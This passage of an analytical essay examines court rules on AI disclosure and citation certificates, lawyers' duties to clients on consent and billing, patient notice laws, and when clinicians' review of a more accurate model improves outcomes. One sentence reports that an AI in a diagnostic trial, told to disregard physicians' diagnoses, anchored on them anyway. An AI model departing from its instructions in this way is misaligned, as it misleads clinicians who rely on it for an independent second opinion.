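A judge who sees the Texas heading knows to check the brief more closely, but not which parts to check. Most Texas attorneys now use AI, and if they all put the heading on their briefs, a judge could hardly treat it as a warning sign. A missing heading can also mislead, because the New York associate who said she had copied fake cases from another lawyer's brief, without using AI herself, could honestly have left it off.

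Lawyers may also disagree about what counts as AI use. The Civil Justice Council's working group could not agree on whether a rule should cover legal research software that contains AI. The group warned that as legal tools incorporate AI, it may soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer has used AI.

### Florida's certificate

Florida has replaced AI disclosure requirements with a statewide rule on citations. Several of its judicial circuits had issued orders requiring people to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, called these orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" of different obligations. It amended the statewide rule on signatures. Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lower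 courts may no longer impose their own requirements about AI disclosure or accuracy, but they may still warn people about the risks.

The amended rule also covers people without lawyers. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a judge can impose penalties including a reprimand, contempt, striking out the document and dismissing the case.

| Court | What the signer must state | Does it help others check? | Does it fix responsibility for citations? |
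|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | That they prepared the brief with generative AI | Slightly | No, it leaves that to Rule 11 |
| Judge Arteaga | Which portions came from AI, which tool, how they used it, and that they verified every citation | Yes | Yes |
| New South Wales | If they used AI for written submissions, that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant | Slightly | Yes |
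| Singapore | Nothing at first, but the court may ask them to declare that they followed its AI guidance | Only if the court asks | Only if the court asks |
| Florida | That the authorities exist and are accurately cited | No | Yes |

The obvious objection to a certificate is that a lawyer's signature already certifies the same thing. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and Florida's old rule had signers represent that they had read the document and that there were good grounds for it. All five lawyers in the Kansas patent case had signed under Rule 11, and a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it would probably sign a longer promise without reading that either. Even supporters of a certificate accept much of this objection. Domingos and Lundell (2026), in *What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now*, want Washington State to require one but describe it as "the same obligation, updated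 for 2026".

The one real change in Florida's wording is that the signer's promise about authorities is unqualified, whereas the signer promises that there are good grounds for the filing only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". Read literally, the wording means that a lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation. The judge need not decide what the lawyer believed or how hard they looked, but can still consider both when choosing a penalty. The new wording should also be easier to follow for people representing themselves, who account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database and may never have heard the term "reasonable inquiry".

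It is less clear whether a lawyer breaks this promise by citing a real case for something it did not decide. A judge could call the citation inaccurate, but the lawyer could reply that the name, court and page number were correct. The New South Wales rule comes closer to addressing this problem because it requires cited cases to be relevant, but a relevant case can still go against the lawyer's argument.

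Nobody appears to have measured whether either kind of rule reduces fake citations. Florida made its change on a single date, so a rough test would be possible: someone could check samples of filings from before and after that date for fake citations, and compare them with filings from a neighbouring state.

### England's proposals

The Civil Justice Council published its interim report in February 2026 and its final report in October. It reached much the same conclusion as Florida about lawyers' own arguments. A lawyer would not have to declare the use of AI in a statement of case (the document that sets out a claim or defence) or a skeleton argument (a written summary of the legal case), as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that the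 consultation found existing duties were considered "sufficient" for these documents.

The final report also rejects a general requirement to name the tool, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The interim report had raised the concern that naming a tool might imply that responsibility had shifted to it from the lawyer. Judge Arteaga's order largely avoids that problem by requiring the certificate as well as the tool's name. The stronger reason not to require the name is that a judge can learn little from it about whether anyone read the cases.

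The council treats evidence differently. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that a witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. This is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. If a witness recalls that a car was "going quite fast" and a model changes this to "travelling at excessive speed", the court receives a stronger claim than the witness made. Witnesses could still use AI for changes that don't affect the substance, such as spelling corrections.

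The declaration makes the witness responsible, but it may be hard to test. According to the interim report, statements prepared with AI could mislead unless someone has to keep notes or a recording of the witness's interview. Without those, the opposing lawyer can only question the witness and see whether their own account matches the statement.

Expert witnesses may use AI to produce substantive content but would have to declare that use in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, 20% had used AI in that role. Requiring this declaration is probably the most useful disclosure rule, because the person who receives the information has the skill and a motive to use it. Suppose an accountant values a company by comparing it with ten similar firms that a model selected. The opposing accountant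 can look for firms the model left out, a check they might not have thought to make from the report alone.

The council's 15 recommendations are not yet binding, and it has asked the committee that writes the civil court rules to draft a new practice direction. Its report also opposed making parties ask for permission to use AI and called for urgent work on people who represent themselves, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026). Some judges may act before the committee does. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes an instruction in November that followed the council's position on experts.

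### What lawyers must tell clients

Unlike a judge, a client owns the confidential information in the case and pays for the work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the main national guidance on confidentiality and fees when lawyers use AI, though each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in an engagement letter is not enough, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Lawyers must also answer truthfully if a client asks whether they used AI, and must tell the client unprompted if a model's output will influence a significant decision, such as one based on the likely outcome of a lawsuit.

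The Washington State Bar Association agrees in *Advisory Opinion* 202505 (2025) that the need to consult the client depends on the circumstances, including the client's expectations and how sensitive the information is. A specific discussion may not be necessary if the tool is designed for legal work and the vendor's contract adequately protects confidentiality.

One of the opinion's examples seems stricter than its general text. Lola, a personal injury lawyer, uses an AI tool that her firm bought, trained and tested. She does not tell her client Jeremy about it and has stopped checking its results carefully. According to the opinion, she should have told him about the tool, explained its risks and the alternatives, and obtained his consent. The example doesn't mention whether the vendor's contract protected Jeremy's information, so it may be about a tool without that protection. Even so,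 a cautious lawyer would probably tell every client after reading the example, but might tell very few after reading only the general text.

Asking for consent makes the most sense when confidentiality is at stake, because clients can decide how much risk to take with their own secrets. Domingos and Lundell, who practise immigration law, argue that entering an asylum seeker's account of persecution into a free AI service that keeps users' data for training may already break the confidentiality rules. An asylum seeker could reasonably refuse to allow this, however accurate the tool is.

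Consent does much less to protect clients from bad work. Jeremy cannot judge how often a legal research tool misstates a case, and his consent would not excuse his lawyer, Lola, from reading the cases she cites. He could choose another lawyer, but that lawyer probably uses similar tools.

Clients can sometimes help check a model's work. In Domingos and Lundell's practice, a model's errors include a misspelled village in Guinea-Bissau, a nonexistent regional official in Senegal and an invented Angolan decree. Legal databases do not cover such details, but a client who has lived in the village may notice the misspelling. If she knows that a model helped draft her declaration, she has a good reason to check the names carefully.

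Their firm tells clients when it uses AI. Many Washington lawyers seem to want clearer rules. In a 2024 survey of the state bar's members, conducted before the advisory opinion, 77% of respondents said the bar's rules and guidance did not adequately cover generative AI. In July 2026 the bar's governors were due to consider proposed comments on AI for the state's conduct rules. The comments would then go to the Washington Supreme Court.

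### Billing for time saved

Disclosure also lets a client check the bill. In another example from the Washington State Bar Association's opinion, a lawyer called Maria uses AI to review a contract in two hours, including checking the result. She bills ten hours because the work would once have taken that long. At $300 an hour, the client would pay $3,000 instead of $600. The opinion calls this fee unreasonable and says it misrepresents her time. Lawyers may charge for time they spend using an AI tool and reviewing its output, but not for the time it saves them.

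A lawyer can treat the tool's cost as office overhead or, if the client agrees in advance, charge for it separately. Formal Opinion 512 takes a similar approach.

The opinion suggests that Maria could instead agree a fee that reflects the value of her work. That would let her keep some of the benefit of working faster, but it would weaken her incentive to check. She can charge for another hour spent reading cases if she bills hourly, but under a fixed fee that hour reduces her profit, and the client has no way of knowing whether she spent it.

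### What patients must be told

The Medical Council of New Zealand bases its requirements on risk. For low-risk AI, a simple statement of how the practice uses it and protects patients' data is enough. If high-risk AI influences clinical decisions, the doctor must explicitly tell the patient. Doctors need informed consent, for example, when a tool records the consultation, when identifiable details leave the main medical record or could be used to train AI, and when AI plays a significant role in diagnosis, treatment or the delivery of care. They must explain how refusing would affect the patient's care, and record whether the patient consented.

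An AI scribe therefore requires consent even though it may have no role in diagnosis. This is sensible, because the patient can easily refuse and the doctor can take notes instead. Refusing is harder when AI is built into a hospital's only scanner, but the patient can at least learn what they would lose by refusing. The main difficulty is deciding which tier applies. A model that drafts a reply about a blood test might be low-risk if the doctor rewrites the draft and high-risk if the doctor only glances at it.

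California and Texas have put patient notices into statute, with different views of what a clinician's review achieves.

| Rule | When it applies | What the patient receives | Effect of review by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025 | Generative AI produces a message about the patient's clinical information | A notice that AI generated the message, and instructions for reaching a human | Removes the need for a notice |
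| Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record | Disclosure that the practitioner uses AI | None; the practitioner must review AI-created records and disclose as well |
| Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026 | AI is used in a health care service or treatment | Disclosure by the day the service starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | None |

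None of the three requires the patient's consent. Their notices serve different purposes. A Texan who learns from the notice that AI influenced a diagnosis can ask the doctor about it or seek a second opinion. California's notice is mainly meant to warn patients that nobody may have checked the message, and to explain how to reach someone who can check it. California's law does not cover administrative messages, such as appointment reminders.

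California's exemption applies if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message. The reasoning is that the message is then the clinician's own and the patient can trust it like any other, which is true if the clinician judges what the draft says. But the statute does not define how careful the review must be, and in Biro's simulation of this task, physicians sent most of the faulty drafts uncorrected. A patient who received one of those messages from a California clinic would see no warning, and so would have less reason to question it than an unreviewed message, which would carry one.

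There are good arguments for the exemption. It gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each message, which probably protects patients more than a label does. Patients who saw the same notice on every message would also soon ignore it. But the law could have kept that incentive without hiding the model's role, by letting clinics replace the warning with a line such as "Drafted with AI and reviewed by Dr Shah". This would tell the patient who is responsible and give the named clinician a reason to read the draft properly.

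### Whether disclosure lowers trust

Professionals may avoid disclosing AI use because they expect people to think less of them, and experiments suggest that people do. In 13 experiments covering various roles, including professors, analysts and designers, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The Transparency Dilemma*) found that people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not mention it. Students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about 20%. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell less among people who thought well of technology.

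Patients seem to react similarly. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from AI, whether alone or working with a doctor. This gives a Californian clinic some reason to prefer the exemption to a disclosure that names both the doctor and the AI.

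The penalty for disclosure can be small, however. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,400 people about replies to patients' messages. On a five-point scale, participants were about 0.3 points more satisfied with replies written by AI than with those written by humans. Telling them that AI, rather than a human, had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by only about 0.1 points. The messages were hypothetical, and participants may have liked the AI's replies partly because they were longer. Their satisfaction also does not show that the replies were correct.

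A fall in trust is sometimes justified, as when a client learns that a lawyer used a tool that often misstates cases. But in the study by Reis and colleagues, the advice was identical whatever its label, so the label gave participants no information about the advice's quality beyond its source. A patient who ignores sound advice because of such a label could come to harm.

It is harder to establish whether the penalty leads professionals to conceal their use. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of employees who used AI said they had hidden it. But most of them were not licensed professionals, and they may have had other reasons, such as a workplace ban. The gap in the Clio survey between lawyers' use of AI and clients' awareness of it could reflect concealment, or lawyers may never have thought to mention it.

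Schilke and Reimann also found that people who used AI lost more trust when someone else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves. Whether disclosure is the safer choice depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a professional would lose an amount of trust *d* by disclosing and a larger amount *e* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*. A professional who conceals then loses *p* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is below *d*/*e*. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, a purely self-interested professional would conceal unless the chance of exposure was above 50%. The chance may well be that high for an invented case in a contested brief, but it is almost certainly lower for an AI-drafted letter to a client or patient.

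A penalty for failing to disclose makes getting caught worse but no more likely. A hospital can set its messaging software to add a notice to any reply that began as a model's draft, so that disclosure doesn't depend on its doctors' candour. That would not work for a doctor who pastes a patient's question into a chatbot on her own phone.

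## What should review achieve when the model is more often right than the expert?

California lets a clinic omit the AI notice from a message that a clinician has reviewed, on the assumption that review makes the message more reliable. Most duties to verify rest on the same assumption. That assumption is safe when the reviewer knows more than the source, as a partner usually does when checking a trainee's draft. But a reviewer who knows less can replace right answers with wrong ones, and on some medical tasks models are now right far more often than the doctors who would check them.

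### Doctors who score below the model they use

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated cases by seeking information and requesting tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

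The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for cases this hard. A simulation also can't establish whether patients would do better. The study compared the physicians with the system, but they didn't review its answers. Still, a physician who solves about a third of these cases seems poorly placed to correct a system that solves five-sixths of them.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians diagnosing written cases scored a median of 76% with GPT-4, an older model, and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use GPT-4 well, so a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), used a version instructed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's, point out disagreements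 and discuss them.

The 70 physicians in that trial did better with the AI, averaging 82% when they consulted it after answering and 85% when they saw its assessment first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, but the differences between it and the assisted groups could be due to chance. The trial therefore does not show that the physicians made the AI's answers worse, and it gives no sign that they improved them.

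*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that such comparisons miss the point, because what matters in clinical practice is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a tool, but it can't justify a duty to review the tool's answers, because the physicians' scores might have risen further if they had accepted every answer. To find out what review adds, we have to compare the reviewed answers with the model's own.

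### The condition for useful review

A reviewer can change the accuracy of a model's answers in two ways: by rescuing answers that were wrong or by spoiling answers that were right. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer rescues, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

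This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*r* > *as*, which means the reviewer must correct more errors than they introduce.

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were initially right in 521 of 736 decisions. CORA, the retrieval system advising them, was right in 644, or 87.5%. It was wrong in 48 of the decisions the physicians initially got right, and right in 171 of the 215 they initially got wrong.

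| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The physicians kept their own right answers in 31 cases where CORA was wrong. They gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of these they never adopted the right answer, and in six they abandoned it after first agreeing with CORA. Their final accuracy was 82.6%, and accepting every answer from CORA would have produced 36 more correct decisions.

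The 87.5% is calculated from the published counts. It is consistent with the accuracy the paper reports for CORA, which was 87.5% on the 192 questions that three physicians rated and 86.4% across the pool the researchers drew their questions from.

The result may not hold in a clinic. The researchers used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which the retrieval software classified its evidence as sufficient. The physicians were told not to consult colleagues or books, which a careful reviewer might do. On open-ended questions based on recent case reports, the same model with retrieval got only 62.2% right. That score isn't directly comparable with the multiple-choice scores, but a model can be better than a doctor on one kind of question and worse on another.

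When the model is right more often than the expert, further improvement in the model makes the reviewer's task harder. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if the reviewer corrects a third of the model's errors, as these physicians did.

| Model's accuracy | Errors | Errors rescued | Right answers the reviewer can spoil before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 67 | 67 of 800 (8.3%) |
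| 87.5% | 125 | 42 | 42 of 875 (4.8%) |
| 93% | 70 | 23 | 23 of 930 (2.5%) |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 3 of 990 (0.3%) |

The physicians spoiled 10.4% of CORA's right answers, which is too many in every row. They would have improved only a model that was right less than about 76% of the time. The 93% row is realistic, because CORA reached that accuracy on the benchmark when it ran on GPT-5. Reviewers might overrule a model less often once they learned how accurate it was, but they would then probably correct fewer of its errors too.

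### When one kind of error does more harm

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If the errors that physicians correct would do *k* times as much harm on average as the errors they introduce, review in the CORA study reduces total harm when 31*k* > 67, or when *k* is above about 2.2.

Suppose each error that review corrects would have done three times as much harm as each error it introduces. Review then prevents 93 units of harm and causes 67, so it is worthwhile despite lowering accuracy. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, review prevents 31 units and still causes 67. Review also takes time that physicians could have spent with patients.

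A hospital could also limit when doctors overrule the model. In the CORA study, physicians who saw no supporting citation correctly kept their own answer 23 times and missed 33 right answers from the model. When at least one citation seemed supportive, they correctly kept their own answer 8 times and missed 28 right ones. The break-even value of *k* is therefore about 1.4 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. (These figures leave out the six cases in which a physician abandoned a right answer that CORA shared.) So a doctor who finds no support for the model's answer has a better case for overruling it, but even then, adopting a wrong answer from the model has to be more harmful than missing a right one.

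Doctors rarely know these numbers for their own work. A general rule to review everything assumes either that they correct more answers than they make wrong or that the model's errors are much more harmful than the ones they introduce. Both may be true of drug doses, where a doctor can quickly recognise a lethal dose and rejecting a sound one may only mean a call to the pharmacist. They are less likely to be true when a doctor has to distinguish two similar rashes.

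### Making reviewers better

Telling doctors that they are responsible may not be enough to improve their review. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 Chinese physicians to four groups and had them diagnose ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% in a control group told nothing about responsibility. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, though that drop could be due to chance.

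The fourth group saw reminders about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and got 71.7% of diagnoses right. These physicians changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, but so did the physicians with equal responsibility, whose accuracy did not improve. The reminders may therefore have helped physicians choose when to change their minds. Each group had only 24 physicians, and busy doctors might start to ignore the reminders. Still, this is some evidence that a prompt at the moment of disagreement helps more than a general rule that the doctor is responsible for everything.

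The order of work also matters because people anchor on the first answer they see, and models may do the same. When physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues gave the AI their own diagnoses along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of them in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had instructions to disregard the physicians' views, but it seems to have followed them anyway. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore leave their own diagnosis out of the request.

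Another approach is to divide the cases between the AI and clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists whose accuracy did not improve on average with help from an image-reading AI, because they gave its results too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would stop radiologists from wrongly overruling the AI's confident answers, but nobody would catch the ones that were wrong, so the approach's safety depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

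### Deferring to the better source

Some philosophers think that a person who has found a more reliable source should stop weighing their own opinion against it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directive should replace the reasons it was based on instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended this "preemption" view to beliefs. She argued that you should let an authority's belief replace your own reasons if you are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out yourself.

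Raz's argument resembles the condition for useful review. Suppose you give an expert's view extra weight but still overrule it when your own reasons seem strong enough. You do as well as the expert when you agree, but when you disagree you rely on your own judgement, which you already knew was less reliable. You would do better to defer every time, unless you have information the expert lacks. In the CORA study, either the physician or the model, but not both, was initially right in 219 decisions, and the model was right in 171 of those (78%).

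Some doctors think AI alone will probably soon provide better care at five basic cognitive tasks than physicians or "physician-controlled hybrids". Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues make this prediction in an August 2026 *JAMA* article, as summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service. They also note that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human.

Jennifer Lackey, the philosopher of testimony, has objected that someone who sets aside all their own reasons cannot notice when the authority is badly wrong. Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones partly answers this objection. His example is a long addition. The total might be wrong by thousands, yet nobody could tell without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong.

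A professional can therefore defer on the difficult reasoning and still reject clear mistakes. The doctor who stopped tacrolimus knows that her AI scribe is wrong to write "Continue tacrolimus," even if it is better at medicine than she is. A doctor who has examined a patient may also know that the model worked from an incomplete history. Preemption is most convincing when the model and the doctor have the same information, as they do in written test cases but often don't in a clinic.

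Loss of skill is a more serious objection, because deferring to the model may be better for each patient today and still make doctors worse at catching errors later. The best-known evidence comes from a different kind of AI, which marks possible growths on live colonoscopy video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using this kind of AI for some patients. In colonoscopies performed without it, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced the AI to 22.4% afterward.

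The study was observational, so differences between the patients or growing workloads may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on video is also different from reasoning about a diagnosis. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. If something similar happens with language models, the reviewer's rescue rate will fall just as the remaining errors become harder to find. Hospitals could have doctors regularly work through cases without AI, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat, or give them practice cases with known answers.

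### Reasons that professionals owe

A second position is that professionals should keep judging for themselves because they owe patients and clients reasons as well as right answers. A patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy needs someone to explain what each would mean for her, and a client deciding whether to settle needs to know why the lawyer thinks the case is weak. If a doctor says only that the software recommended surgery, the patient cannot weigh or question the advice.

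Professional decisions also often have no correct answer, so the model cannot be right about them more often than the expert. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently because one cares more about living longer and the other about staying at home. The experiments above mostly used questions with an answer key, so they provide little evidence about such decisions.

The main objection is that doctors also owe patients the right diagnosis. Few patients would accept a higher risk of misdiagnosis so that their doctor could sincerely say she had reached the diagnosis herself. A doctor's duty to give reasons also doesn't require a right to overrule the model. She can study the model's explanation, test it against the patient's history and explain it in her own words while still adopting its diagnosis. She should be honest that the diagnosis came from the model, since a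 rationale she constructed afterwards would mislead the patient about how she decided.

That reply works only if the model's explanation reflects why its answer is likely to be right. If it doesn't, the most honest reason to give for following the model may be its record on similar patients, which is a legitimate reason if someone has measured that record.

### Checking the tool instead of each answer

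The third position would shift most of the professional's duty from checking individual answers to choosing, testing and auditing the tool. Doctors already treat laboratory tests this way, relying on a calibrated analyser but questioning a result that doesn't fit the patient.

A hospital would first test a language model on the kinds of cases the hospital treats, using answers that specialists had established independently. It would then sample live work and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. It should also record doctors' first and final answers, to count how many of the model's errors they correct and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. The hospital could then use the counts for each task to require review where it helps and drop it where it does harm.

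Estimating accuracy takes more cases than one practitioner could check. To estimate an accuracy of about 87.5% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital would need to check about 470 answers. It would need another 470 or so for each group of patients it wanted to assess separately. A large hospital or a professional body could do this, but a lawyer working alone would have to rely on someone else's audit.

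The best objection to relying on audits is that they protect patients on average, while a professional owes a duty to each patient. A model that passes with 99% accuracy will still give some patients a dangerous answer, and the hospital's good testing won't protect them. Relying on audits would also shift responsibility from a licensed person to an institution that may give accuracy little weight, as Ontario's procurement agency did when it approved AI scribes.

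The objection is strongest against replacing review entirely. A doctor who reads an answer before acting on it can catch clear mistakes with little effort, whatever the audit found. But for difficult judgements, requiring each doctor to second-guess a model that is more often right also fails individual patients, and those failures are harder to see. An audit would at least count them. It would also let a regulator check whether a hospital had tested the new version.

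Hospitals should eventually measure patients' health as well as accuracy. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. When reviewers correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, the change may sometimes make no difference to the patient.

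### Why fake citations are the easy case

None of this excuses the lawyers who filed invented cases. A lawyer doesn't need to be better than the model at legal research to look up a citation in a database and see whether the case exists. This check catches nearly every invented case and almost never rejects a real one, apart from the occasional decision missing from the database. In the terms used above, *r* is close to 1 and *s* is close to zero, so the check improves the results of even a very accurate model.

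Checking citations also takes little time. At a minute each, 40 citations take 40 minutes. If only one citation in 1,000 were invented and errors were independent, a 40-citation brief would still have about a 4% chance (1 − 0.999^40) of containing at least one invented citation.

Checking what a real case decided is harder than checking that it exists, but a lawyer can often do it by reading the opinion. The physicians in the CORA study could read the cited passages too, but judging whether a passage established the answer took much of the medical knowledge they had consulted the model for. Lawyers penalized for fake citations skipped a check that would have worked, whereas a rule that punished doctors for every uncaught diagnostic error would often penalize them for errors they had no reliable way to catch. Mock jurors also already tend to blame a radiologist who overrules a correct AI.
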